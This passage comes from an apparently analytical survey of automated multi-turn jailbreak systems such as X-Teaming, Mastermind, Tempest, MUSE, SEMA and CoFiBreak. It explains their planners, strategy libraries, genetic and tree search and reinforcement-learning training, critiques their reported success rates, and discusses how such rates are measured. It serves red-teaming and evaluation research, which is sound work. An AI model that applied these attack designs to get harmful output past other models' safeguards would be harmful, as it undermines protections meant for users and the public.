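If the score is too low, the optimiser rewrites the message up to four times. If the score is still too low after that, the system keeps the best exchange from that phase and moves on. A score of 5 ends the attack.

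If the target is the chatbot that must not reveal the murderer in a detective novel, the planner might invent a book-club organiser who asks about the setting, the suspects, their alibis and finally the ending. If the first two replies score 2 and 3 but the reply about the alibis scores only 2, the optimiser rewrites that question. The reply to the first rewrite might score 2 again and the reply to the second 4. The conversation then moves on to the question about the ending, and the reply scores 5. The attack has used six turns, because the two weaker versions of the alibi question count towards the limit of seven even though they are dropped from the conversation. If a plan runs out of phases before the turns run out, the planner adds more, keeping the persona and the earlier phases.

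The rule compares each score only with the previous one. If the target refuses every question, the score stays at 1 and never falls, so the published algorithm never starts the optimiser. The system then has to rely on planner revisions and its other plans.

### X-Teaming's results

Rahman and colleagues ran X-Teaming on the usual 159 HarmBench goals. The table lists the main results, the maximum number of messages the system could send per goal, and the average number of plans it used per success.

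| Target | ASR | Maximum messages per goal | Plans per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 98.1% | 70 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 94.3% | 70 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.4% | 70 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.5% | 70 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.2% | 500 | 4.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.9% | 500 | 11.0 |

The paper's headline figure is "up to 98.1%", but its appendix reports 99.4% for Qwen-2.5-32B, which was also the attacker model.

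The two Claude results come from a larger search, with all 50 plans, ten turns per conversation and five rewrites per message, so the 96.2% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet is not comparable with the 94.3% on GPT-4o. Even with the larger search, X-Teaming beat an earlier attack, ActorAttack, by only 1.4 points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Llama-3-70B it did slightly worse, at 84.9% against 85.5%. The gain was much larger on Gemini 2.0 Flash, where ActorAttack reached 42.1%. ActorAttack prepares most of its questions before the conversation begins, so planning during the conversation did not help equally on every model.

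Successful conversations averaged between 3.4 and 5 turns, not counting the failed conversations before them. In the published algorithm, a failed conversation runs to its turn limit. Including failed conversations at that length, a success took about six messages on DeepSeek V3 and about 100 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where ten plans typically failed before one worked.

GPT-4o both steered the attacks and judged which ones succeeded. Its judgments matched those of HarmBench's classifier 84.5% of the time.

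X-Teaming's plans also varied more than ActorAttack's. Rahman and colleagues measured variety as one minus the similarity of two texts' embeddings. For the same goal, X-Teaming's plans averaged 0.70 and ActorAttack's averaged 0.28, while their messages averaged 0.47 and 0.29. Some of the planner's variety may disappear when the attacker turns plans into messages. An illustration in the paper shows ten plans for one goal, with an average of 0.82. The team describes these plans as randomly selected in the paper, but as the ten most dissimilar of 50 on the *𝕏-Teaming* project page.

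### What X-Teaming's parts contribute

Rahman and colleagues tested the parts of the system by varying one setting at a time. The target was a version of Llama-3-8B with extra training to resist multi-turn attacks, and the goals came from a separate validation set. All the published percentages are multiples of 1/41, so the set appears to have had 41 goals, each worth 2.4 percentage points.

With seven turns and no optimiser, ten plans succeeded on 29 of the 41 goals (70.7%), and 40 plans succeeded on 40 of them (97.6%). With ten plans, allowing one rewrite per message raised the count to 38, as did adding an eighth turn without rewriting. More attempts of almost any kind helped, and rewriting was a fairly efficient way to add them.

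The smaller differences are harder to interpret. Success fell from 38 goals with eight turns to 36 with ten, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to "context dilution" in long conversations. But extra turns cannot lower a conversation's best score, so the drop must come from different plans or messages in the longer runs, or from chance. Chance could easily account for it, since two tests of this model at the standard settings of ten plans, seven turns and four rewrites also differed by two goals (90.2% and 95.1%).

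In the *SoK* survey, Li and colleagues tested planning more cleanly by comparing three versions of X-Teaming on 100 goals, with the same attacker model, seven turns and the same number of retries. The first version followed one fixed plan. The second usually chose the plan with the best scores so far from a pool, but occasionally chose one at random. In the third, a language model read the full history and decided what to do.

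| Target | Fixed plan | Choice by score | Choice by language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 77% | 81% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 64% | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47% | 60% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 27% | 34% | 47% |

Success rose at both steps on all four targets. The first step added both extra plans and a way of choosing between them, so it does not isolate the value of choosing. The second step kept the pool but replaced a simple scoring rule with an agent that can reason about why a conversation is failing. Success rose by 10 to 18 points at this step, which is good evidence that adaptive planning helps, although the attacker also used more computation in the third version.

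### Mastermind's planner, executor and controller

X-Teaming writes new plans for every goal and keeps nothing afterwards. Mastermind combines a similar team of agents with a strategy library, which Li and colleagues call a knowledge repository.

At the start of a conversation, the planner, which runs on DeepSeek V3, receives the goal and any strategies retrieved from the repository and writes a step-by-step plan. Each step contains an instruction and a description of how the target should respond if the step works.

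The executor, Gemma 3 27B, writes the messages. It takes the goal, the plan and the conversation so far as input, determines how far the conversation has progressed, and produces the next message. The plan supplies a route to the goal, so the executor does not have to invent one.

The controller then compares the target's reply with the response the plan expected, and takes one of three actions:

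- **Proceed.** If the reply meets the expectation, or comes close enough, the exchange joins the conversation history and the executor starts the next step.
- **Refine.** If the target refuses or goes off course, the controller diagnoses the failure and gives the executor feedback. The executor rewrites the message, and the new exchange replaces the failed one.
- **Abort.** After a set number of failed refinements in a row, the controller ends the conversation and the planner makes a new plan.

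This check differs from X-Teaming's, which always scores replies against the final goal. Suppose the second step of a plan for the detective novel is to get a list of suspects. A full list meets the controller's expectation, so the plan proceeds, even though the list barely helps identify the murderer. In X-Teaming, the same reply could score lower than the previous one and trigger a pointless rewrite.

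Mastermind also has a judge that scores each reply from 1 to 10 against the goal. These scores guide the search between conversations, while the controller makes the decisions within each conversation.

Li and colleagues limit each conversation to ten turns, but a refined message replaces the old one within the same turn. The limit counts only the exchanges kept in the history, so the target can receive more than ten messages. If the controller allowed three refinements per turn, for example, the target could receive up to 40.

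### Turning successful conversations into strategies

Mastermind builds its repository before the main attack by pursuing 200 practice goals against a sandbox model, Llama 3.3 70B. Li and colleagues had a commercial language model generate these goals in categories similar to those of the test goals, with no overlap between the two sets.

The planner starts without any strategies. After a failed conversation, it reads the transcript, identifies what went wrong and revises the plan. After a successful one, a distiller agent extracts one or more strategies from the plan and transcript, leaving out the subject matter. The repository also records which combination of strategies worked for each practice goal.

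This produces many near-duplicates. To reduce them, the system computes an embedding of each strategy and clusters similar ones. The distiller then merges the duplicates in each cluster and keeps variants that work differently. The merged lists form the new repository, and the system repeats the process until the number of strategies stops changing.

AutoDAN-Turbo's summariser compares a better attempt with a worse one, whereas Mastermind's distiller receives only the successful attempt and so has less evidence of which parts of the conversation mattered. Even if Llama 3.3 70B would have answered a plain request, the strategies in the plan would still enter the repository. Comparing a failed plan with the revision that worked could help by showing what changed, but the published method does not pass the failed plan to the distiller.

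### Searching for combinations

Mastermind's main attack treats the choice of strategies as a search problem. Li and colleagues call this fuzzing, after the practice of testing software with many altered inputs. Mastermind alters the combination of strategies and leaves the wording to the planner and executor.

With $N$ strategies in the repository, a combination is a vector $x$ of $N$ bits. Bit $x_k$ is 1 if the plan uses strategy $k$ and 0 if it does not. Let $F(x; g)$ be the best reply score when the planner writes a plan for goal $g$ from those strategies and the agents carry it out against the target. The search looks for

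$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in \{0,1\}^N} F(x; g)$$

Even 40 strategies give about a trillion combinations, too many to try, so Mastermind searches them with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with combinations that worked on the most similar practice goals, then repeats three operations.

Selection picks parents by tournament, which means drawing a few combinations and keeping the one with the highest score. Crossover makes a child $z$ from two parents $x$ and $y$. For each bit it tosses a fair coin $c_k$, and takes the bit from $x$ if $c_k = 1$ or from $y$ if $c_k = 0$. Mutation then turns $z$ into the finished child $z'$ by flipping a few bits. Here $f_k$ is 1 if bit $k$ flips, which has a small probability $p_m$, and 0 if it does not:

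$$z_k = c_k x_k + (1 - c_k)\, y_k, \qquad z'_k = |z_k - f_k|$$

Here is one generation with four strategies, A to D, and invented scores. Suppose a score of 8 counts as success.

| Combination | A | B | C | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The first tournament draws combinations 1 and 2, and 2 wins. The second draws 3 and 4, and 4 wins. The parents are 0110 and 0011. Both lack A and contain C, so every child starts with A off and C on. B and D each depend on a coin toss, so the four equally likely children are 0010, 0111 and copies of the two parents.

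Suppose crossover produces 0111 and 0010. Mutation leaves the first unchanged and switches on A in the second, making it 1010. The planner writes one plan from B, C and D and another from A and C. The agents hold both conversations, and the best reply scores 5 in the first and 8 in the second. The second conversation succeeds with a combination that crossover alone could not have produced, because neither parent contained A. If it had scored 7, the search would have continued, with 1010 a strong candidate for the next round of parents.

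Each score requires a whole conversation, so testing these two children takes up to 20 turns, plus extra messages if the controller requests refinements.

Mutation also tends to make plans more crowded. If $k$ of the $N$ strategies are switched on, the expected number after mutation is

$$k + p_m(N - 2k)$$

If three of 100 strategies are on and each strategy has a 2% chance of being flipped, the average number switched on rises to about 4.9 in one generation, because many more strategies are off than on. Selection has to counter this by favouring shorter combinations when they score better.

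### Mastermind's results

Li and colleagues tested Mastermind with 200 HarmBench goals on 15 target models, all from 2025 or earlier, and used GPT-4o to judge success. They compared it with Crescendo, ActorAttack, X-Teaming and Siren, which uses a specially trained attacker model. The table shows results for six of the targets and the average over all 15.

| Target | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Mastermind |
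|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 40% | 74% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 81% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36% | 79% | 90% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 60% | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 52% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 44% | 60% |
| Average of 15 targets | 37% | 70% | 87% |

Mastermind had the highest success rate on every target. Nearly all its successes against most models came in the first few turns, but against GPT-5 they kept accumulating through all ten, so a shorter limit would have made GPT-5 look safer. Mastermind's average success rate stayed at 80% or above when the team added each of three defences to five of the targets.

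The size of Mastermind's lead depends on the goals used. Li and colleagues repeated the test on five target models with 60 StrongREJECT goals. On these models, Crescendo averaged 35% with the HarmBench goals and 79% with the StrongREJECT goals. X-Teaming rose from 76% to 82%, while Mastermind stayed at about 91–92%. Mastermind's lead therefore shrank from 57 points to 12 over Crescendo, and from 17 points to 9 over X-Teaming.

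### Unequal budgets

A fair comparison would give each attack the same number of messages per goal. Li and colleagues report ten turns per conversation for Mastermind, but no population size, number of generations or cap on refinements. They give no message limits for the four rival attacks. If Mastermind ran five generations of ten combinations, it would use 50 conversations and up to 500 turns for one goal, while X-Teaming's standard settings allow 70 messages.

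The rivals' scores suggest that these systems were run with different settings than in earlier papers. ActorAttack succeeded on 28% of goals against GPT-4o in this comparison, but Rahman and colleagues list it at 84.5%. X-Teaming reached 52% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 96.2% in its own paper, where it could send up to 500 messages per goal. The sets of goals also differ, but probably not enough to explain gaps of more than 40 points.

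Papers can test the same attack with very different budgets. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) ran Crescendo with five turns and one extra backtrack, a much smaller budget than its inventors allowed. On GPT-5, Zhang and colleagues found that cutting X-Teaming from 50 messages to ten lowered its success rate from 56.6% to 31.8%. This 25-point drop is larger than Mastermind's 16-point lead over X-Teaming on the same model. Mastermind may well be the stronger attack, but its published results don't show whether its lead comes from a better method or a longer search.

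### Where the gains on GPT-5 come from

Li and colleagues also built Mastermind up one part at a time, using GPT-5 as the target:

| Version | Success rate | Goals out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Executor only | 30% | 15 |
| With planner | 46% | 23 |
| With planner and controller | 56% | 28 |
| Full system, with repository | 66% | 33 |

The test used only 50 goals, so each 10-point step is a net gain of five goals. Suppose the repository won five new goals and lost none, which is the clearest result these totals allow. If it actually made no difference, each goal that changed would be equally likely to change in either direction. The probability that all five would change the same way is then

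$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 0.06$$

The evidence that adding the repository helped is suggestive at best, and weaker still if the addition also lost some goals. The same applies to the controller. The planner's gain of eight goals is more convincing, because on the same assumption it would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Chance is very unlikely to explain the whole rise from 15 goals to 33.

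The version with planner and controller succeeded almost twice as often as the executor alone, but its average harmfulness rating was slightly lower, at 3.34 against 3.40 on a scale from 0 to 5. If these averages cover all 50 goals, the executor's failed attempts must have averaged at least 2.7, even if every success scored 5. Many of the failures would then be replies that contained part of what the attacker wanted. The planner and controller may have helped mostly by turning such replies into ones the judge counted as successes.

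A second test varied the size of the repository. Success rose from about 36% with no strategies to 66% with all of them, and Li and colleagues conclude that the repository is a key reason for Mastermind's performance. But the version with a planner and controller, which also had no repository, scored 56%. The two results without stored strategies differ by 20 points, or ten goals, and they do not explain why.

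The 56% version may have done better because it could learn from its failures. Li and colleagues say it works like the practice stage, in which the planner studies a failed conversation and revises the plan. The full system with an empty repository may have lacked this step, leaving its genetic search with nothing to combine. An attacker without a library would presumably still revise its plans, so 56% is the fairer baseline, and measured against it the repository adds about 10 points rather than 30.

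Even those 10 points cannot be credited to the repository alone, because the full system also adds the genetic search, which means more conversations per goal. No published test compares the genetic search with random combinations from the same repository over the same number of conversations, so it is unclear whether crossover and mutation help or whether any varied set of attempts would do as well.

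The choice of planner model mattered more than any of these parts. The full system succeeded on about 65% of goals against GPT-5 with DeepSeek V3 as planner, but on only about 30% with Llama 3.3 70B, which was no better than the executor working alone in the first test. A weak planner appears to cancel out the benefit of the other parts. A system like Mastermind should therefore get stronger as general-purpose models improve at planning, without any change to its design.

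### Do the strategies transfer?

Mastermind's strategies all came from attacks on Llama 3.3 70B, and it later succeeded on 92% of the test goals against that model. It did about as well against models from other developers, with 95% on Qwen 2.5 72B, 94% on DeepSeek V3 and 93% on GPT-4o. Li and colleagues conclude that the strategy repository captures general weaknesses rather than quirks of Llama.

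The strategies remain usable on other models, but these scores do not measure transfer alone. For each new target, the genetic search adjusts the combinations it tries based on scores for that target's replies, and the controller adapts each message to the replies. A high score on GPT-4o could therefore come from strategies that work everywhere or from a search that finds the few that work on GPT-4o. The planner and executor also achieve a good deal without stored strategies, as the GPT-5 test showed, but the paper has no such baseline for Qwen, DeepSeek V3 or GPT-4o.

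Li and colleagues also tried agents that had not helped build the repository, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner or Llama 3.3 70B as executor. Success stayed above 75% on the standard targets. This makes it less likely that the strategies work only with the models used to find them, but the search still adapted to each target. To measure transfer separately from this adaptation, a tester could fix the combinations that worked on the sandbox model, run each once against a new target, and compare the results with those of plans written without the repository.

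## Attackers that search conversation branches or learn by training

Mastermind needs a whole conversation to test one combination of strategies. A tree-search attacker compares messages within a conversation. It tries several at the same turn, then uses the replies to decide which versions of the conversation to continue. A trained attacker does most of its searching in advance by practising on a target. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so that it writes successful messages more often. Tree-search and trained attackers don't need a written strategy library.

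### Several conversations at once: Tempest

*Tempest* (Zhou and Arel, 2025) searches breadth-first, moving all its open conversations forward by one turn before taking any of them further. At each turn, the attacker writes several messages for every open conversation. The target answers them all, and a judge scores each reply from 0 for a refusal to 10 for full compliance. The system adds up the scores in each conversation, continues those with the highest totals and drops the rest. It also keeps a shared record of partial disclosures.

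In the detective-novel example, suppose the attacker has two conversations open and writes two alternative next messages for each, creating four branches with totals of 5, 3, 2 and 0. If the system keeps two, it continues the branches with 5 and 3 and drops the others. If the chatbot ruled out the butler in the branch with 2, the attacker can still use that clue in the two that continue.

In conversations of at most five turns, Tempest succeeded on 97% of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench against GPT-4, 100% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 92% against Llama-3.1-70B. An AI research system called Zochi did the experiments and wrote Zhou and Arel's paper, and people checked the results and code.

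Nearly all of Tempest's advantage on GPT-4 came from branching. With a single branch, it succeeded on 41% of goals, between one attempt with Crescendo (31.7%) and one with GOAT (46.6%). Five branches raised this to 97%, while ten separate attempts with GOAT reached 87.9%.

Zhou and Arel's claim that branching saves messages is less certain. They compare Tempest's average of 48 messages per success with 60 for GOAT, but 60 is GOAT's full budget for ten attempts. GOAT succeeded on 46.6% of goals with its first six messages. If it stopped there on those goals and used all 60 messages on the others, it would average about 35 messages per goal.

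Tempest's scoring also has a weakness in long conversations. A harmless opening question receives no credit, even if it makes a later question much more likely to work, so the system may drop a conversation that would have succeeded later.

### Monte Carlo tree search: MUSE

Monte Carlo tree search, best known from programs that play Go, judges a move by how the games containing it turn out. For a jailbreak, the moves are messages and a game is a conversation. Each round of the search has four steps:

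1. Starting from the first turn, follow the most promising moves already in the tree.
2. On reaching the edge of the tree, add a new move.
3. Continue the conversation until it succeeds or runs out of turns.
4. Record the result at every move along the path.

After many rounds, the tree shows how often each move led to success. The search can't simply repeat the move with the best record, because an untried alternative may be better. It therefore adds a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. For a conversation $c$ and a possible next move $a$, the usual rule is

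$$\mathrm{UCT}(c,a) = \frac{Q(c,a)}{N(c,a)} + \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(c)}{N(c,a)}}$$

Here $Q(c,a)$ is the number of successes after that move, $N(c,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $N(c)$ is the number of times the search has reached this point. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to exploration. The table applies the rule to three possible questions about the detective novel, with invented results and $\lambda = 1$.

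| Next question | Tries | Successes | Success rate | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who are the suspects? | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| What are their alibis? | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 1.21 |
| Where is the story set? | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.52 | 1.52 |

The search next tries the question about the setting, which has failed but has been tried only once. If it fails again, its total drops to 1.09, and the question about alibis then has the highest total, 1.23.

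*MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to choose between general moves, such as bringing in a related subject or breaking the goal into smaller questions. A language model then writes the message. After each turn, the system also asks the target the original forbidden question, with the conversation so far as context, to see whether it will now answer. This check isn't added to the conversation, but it requires an extra message.

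MUSE's attack succeeded on an average of 37.8% of HarmBench goals across five target models, compared with 20.9% for ActorAttack. Its success rate was 78.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, 24.0% on GPT-4o and 6.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Yan and colleagues removed any one kind of move, success on Llama-3-8B fell from about 36% to between 29% and 31%. Using several kinds of moves therefore helped, but this experiment doesn't test the tree search itself, which would require a comparison with randomly chosen moves over the same number of messages.

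*Not All Turns Matter* includes a less favourable test, with one attempt of up to five turns per goal. MUSE did slightly better than X-Teaming on Qwen2.5-7B, at 51.6% against 46.5%, but much worse on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, at 6.9% against 36.5%. A single short attempt may leave little room for a search that improves through repetition.

### Learning from whole conversations: SEMA

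An attacker that uses tree search builds a new tree for each goal. Reinforcement learning can carry experience from one goal to the next by making high-scoring outputs more likely. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker this way in *SEMA*, without giving it any existing strategies or example attacks.

SEMA's attacker writes all its messages before the conversation begins. During training, it writes several of these scripts for the same goal, and a program runs each one against a practice target. A judge scores only the target's last reply. Training then makes scripts with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

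The score multiplies the reply's relevance to the goal by the average of its ratings for harmfulness and detail, so an irrelevant reply scores close to zero. Without the relevance rating, average success on AdvBench, an older set of 520 harmful requests, fell from 67.5% to 50.4%. Feng and colleagues also tried rewarding the attacker only for avoiding refusals. The attacker learned to ask completely harmless questions, which the targets never refused but never led to a jailbreak.

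A fixed script can't respond when the target refuses a question. But the attacker never sees the target's polite replies, so those replies can't distract it from its goal. It can also quickly write another script if one fails. Against GPT-4.1-mini, SEMA succeeded on 79.8% of HarmBench goals with one attempt per goal and 96.8% with up to five.

The comparison with interactive attacks is fairest on GPT-4.1-mini, because Crescendo and most of the other interactive attacks held their conversations with that model. Feng and colleagues then sent the resulting messages to the other targets, where the attacks could not adapt to the replies. On GPT-4.1-mini, Crescendo reached 47.8%, and the strongest rival, Jigsaw Puzzle, which splits a request into parts, reached 62.3%.

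SEMA's results on GPT-OSS-20B depended heavily on the judge. Its success rate on HarmBench goals was 57.9% when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, 39.0% with the HarmBench classifier and 15.1% with a language model as judge. The same three measures gave 91.7%, 14.1% and 3.2% for ActorAttack, whose conversations often avoided a refusal by drifting to a harmless subject.

### Which turn earned the success?

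SEMA's training compares scripts written for the same goal. If script $i$ earns a score $R_i$, and the scores in its group have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the training signal is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Every message in the script receives this same signal. Suppose an attacker asks the chatbot about the novel's suspects, then about the weather, and then gets the murderer's name. Training rewards the weather question as much as the one about the suspects. Working out how much each turn contributed is called credit assignment, and researchers have tried several ways to do it.

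An earlier trained attacker, TROJail, added hand-designed rewards for individual turns. TRACE, the method in *Not All Turns Matter*, deletes one earlier exchange from a successful conversation and has the target answer the last message again. If the target still gives the harmful answer, the deleted exchange earns less credit. By this test, slightly more than half of the earlier turns in successful attacks were unnecessary. The test can mislead when two turns have the same effect, because deleting either one leaves the result unchanged and makes both look unnecessary. For failed conversations, TRACE instead penalises turns that look out of place compared with turns at the same stage of successful conversations.

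*MJ* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) scores every reply and gives each message credit for its immediate reply and for the replies that follow. It compares both with the same turn in other conversations about the same goal. Suppose the replies score 4, 1 and 1 in one conversation and 1, 1 and 1 in another. A method that compares totals would reward all three messages in the first conversation, but MJ rewards only the opening message because the other two did no better than their counterparts. MJ can still credit an irrelevant second message for the third message's success when the opening message caused it.

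DialTree, which Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues introduced in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025), trains an attacker with tree search, branching its practice conversations at each turn. Two branches have the same history until they split, which makes their outcomes easier to compare because any difference must come from what follows the split. Once trained, the attacker holds a single conversation and reacts to the replies without searching.

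DialTree's attacker was trained against only one model, Llama-3.2-1B, which is very small. With one attempt of up to five turns per goal, it succeeded on an average of 81.5% of HarmBench goals across 12 other models, including 71% on Claude 4 Sonnet. X-Teaming averaged about 37% in the same test. DialTree's attacker first learned from 397 curated conversations, although Guo and colleagues say their method needs no manually curated data.

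The TRACE experiments give the best indication of how much credit assignment matters. Across three targets and three sets of goals, a small untrained attacker succeeded in an average of 29.0% of single attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives every turn equal credit, raised this to 72.4%, and TRACE raised it to 85.0%. Ordinary training therefore added about 43 points, and finer credit assignment added about 13 more.

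MJ's lead over SEMA is harder to interpret. When each system had three attempts of five turns and a success at any turn counted, MJ averaged 98.3% over four targets and SEMA 86.6%. Counting this way favours MJ, because MJ's training rewards every reply while SEMA's rewards only the last. When Park and colleagues counted only the last reply of a single attempt, the two systems tied at about 71% on Llama-3.1-8B, the model both were trained against. MJ still did better on the other targets, averaging 57.2% against SEMA's 43.9%.

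Both systems succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B in this last-reply test. This is weak evidence that the model is safe, because neither attacker had trained against it. In the TRACE experiments, training against GPT-OSS-20B raised success on HarmBench goals from 22.6% to 82.8%. The resulting attacker succeeded on only 56.0% of goals against Llama-3.1-8B. An attacker trained against both models succeeded on about 84% of goals against each.

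### Learning during the attack: Red-TTT

The trained attackers described so far stop learning once the real attack begins. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps training its attacker during the attack. It divides the prompts for each goal into rounds and scores the replies after each round. It then adjusts a small add-on to the attacker's weights, concentrating on the highest-scoring prompts because one success is enough. It discards the add-on before starting the next goal.

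Hu and colleagues tested Red-TTT on single prompts, using three starting attackers and four targets. Their control used the same attackers and the same number of prompts per goal (120), but no learning. Average success was 55.9% for the control and 72.4% for Red-TTT, which did better in all 12 pairings of attacker and target. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the control averaged 47.2% and Red-TTT 63.7%. Because both versions had the same number of tries, extra sampling can't explain the gain.

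However, Red-TTT's success rate depends on the details of its design. In one pairing, it succeeded on 66% of goals, compared with 49% for the control. Changing a single part of Red-TTT, such as how it weighted the best prompts, lowered its success rate to between 46% and 56%.

The same experiment casts some doubt on search that relies on feedback. With 120 prompts per goal, PAIR averaged about 14% and the tree-search method TAP about 15%, far below the control, which used plain repeated sampling. The attackers were all versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, which may be too weak to make good use of feedback.

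### Collapse onto one trick: CoFiBreak

Training can make an attacker repetitive. Once an approach works on the practice target, each success makes the attacker more likely to use it again and less likely to try others. Such an attacker can have a high success rate yet reveal only one weakness.

*CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added two rewards for variety to SEMA's method. One favours strategies that are rare among the attacker's other scripts for the same goal. The other favours scripts that differ in details such as persona and format, measured using embeddings with information about the goal removed. Only scripts that already work fairly well can earn these rewards. In a small test without that condition, variety increased but success fell from 66.7% to 41.3%.

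To measure variety, Song and colleagues labelled each turn of the successful conversations using a separate list of 397 detailed strategies. They compared the systems at equal numbers of successes, since a more successful attacker has more chances to use different strategies. CoFiBreak used 1.9 times as many distinct strategies as SEMA on GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many on Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

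Greater variety often came with more success on models the attacker hadn't trained on. With ten attempts per HarmBench goal, CoFiBreak succeeded on 52.8% of goals against Claude Opus 4.6 and 35.2% against GPT-5-mini, while SEMA reached 24.5% and 23.3%. On AdvBench goals, however, SEMA did better against GPT-5-mini, with 26.9% to CoFiBreak's 20.0%.

### Cost and readability

Song and colleagues also measured the resources needed to write one attack on a HarmBench goal. The last column of the table shows their diversity score, which is based on how much a system's messages differ in meaning after removing information about the goal.

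| System | Type of attacker | Tokens per attack | Seconds per attack | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Strategy library | 1,200 | 3.6 | 0.34 |
| Crescendo | Prompted, interactive | 26,536 | 2.6 | 0.32 |
| X-Teaming | Several agents | 12,183 | 7.6 | 0.29 |
| TROJail | Trained, interactive | 8,536 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| SEMA | Trained, fixed script | 760 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| CoFiBreak | Trained, fixed script | 666 | 0.05 | 0.36 |

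These figures leave out training and library building. They also favour fixed scripts, because they include an interactive attack's conversation with the target but not the sending of SEMA's and CoFiBreak's finished messages. Even counting training, a trained attacker uses little compute per goal when a tester has many goals or repeats the test often. Tree search needs little training or building beforehand, but it has to run its extra branches for every goal. Red-TTT has to train again for every goal.

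A strategy library is the easiest of these to inspect, because a tester can read an entry, check whether it works and remove it if it doesn't. A search tree records the messages and their results, which show what worked for one goal but don't give a general lesson. A trained attacker's knowledge is in its weights, so a tester has to collect its successful conversations and work out what they have in common. Song and colleagues could do this at scale because they had an existing list of strategies, but a fixed list may miss or mislabel a new trick.

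## Controlled comparisons: what attack success rates measure

Published success rates for the same attack on the same model can differ widely. Li and colleagues ran Crescendo against GPT-4o for the Mastermind paper, and it succeeded on 44% of HarmBench goals. Zhang and colleagues measured 74.2% for the same attack and target, also on HarmBench goals. In *Reject, Remember, Retry*, Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Crescendo as a baseline for their own attack, R3, and measured 4.4% per run with one attacker model and 6.7% with another. X-Teaming's success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 96.2% in its own paper and 52% in the Mastermind paper.

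Chance can't explain gaps this large. A rate of 74.2% means 118 successes on 159 goals, and 4.4% means four successes on 90. But the tests shared little except the names of the attack and the target. Li and colleagues used 200 HarmBench goals, Zhang and colleagues 159, and Novikova and colleagues 90. Zhang and colleagues ran Crescendo with Qwen-2.5-32B as the attacker and allowed up to 50 messages per goal. Novikova and colleagues used two Mistral models from February 2024, allowed 20 messages per run and cut each reply off at 512 tokens. GPT-4o judged success in Li's and Zhang's tests, following different instructions in each, and an open model called CompassJudge-32B judged it in Novikova's.

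### What a success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. If the first figure counts survivors after two years and the second after three, the difference is weak evidence of which treatment is better, however many patients took part. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that researchers often make the same mistake when comparing jailbreaks, because they treat the success rate as a fact about the attack or the model when it is only an estimate of an underlying quantity.

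Three choices determine what an attack success rate measures. The first is the population of harmful goals that the test goals are meant to represent. The second is the test conditions, including the target's settings, the attacker's resources, and the rule for combining repeated attempts at a goal into one result. The third is the success criterion, which defines exactly which replies count as failures of the target's safeguards.

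Two attack success rates can be compared if they meet two requirements. The first, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities must be worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that the test's goals and judge must measure those quantities accurately. A tester could define success as any reply containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

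### How the number of attempts changes the quantity

Let $p(g)$ be the probability that one attempt at goal $g$ succeeds. With one attempt per goal, the success rate estimates the average of $p(g)$ over the population of goals. With $K$ independent attempts, where one success is enough, it estimates a different quantity:

$$\alpha_K = \mathbb{E}_g\left[1 - (1 - p(g))^K\right]$$

Suppose a tester tries to make two chatbots reveal the endings of 100 novels. The first chatbot reveals any ending in 10% of attempts. The second never reveals half of the endings, and reveals each of the others in 20% of attempts. With one attempt per novel, both have an expected success rate of 10%. With ten attempts per novel, the expected rates are

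$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - 0.8^{10}\right) \approx 45\%$$

The second chatbot looks safer over ten attempts, although an average attempt is equally likely to succeed on either. Both measurements are correct. The single-attempt rate measures how often a user succeeds in one try, and the ten-attempt rate measures how many secrets a persistent user can get.

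Comparing one attack's best result from many replies with another's result from a single reply can make the first attack look far better. Huang and colleagues reported that their method, which varies only the settings a model uses to choose its next word, succeeded on 89% of requests against Llama 2 13B, while GCG succeeded on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that Huang and colleagues drew 392 replies per request for their own method and used a scoring model to pick the most harmful one, but drew only one reply per request for GCG. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply will succeed at least once in 392 replies about 98% of the time.

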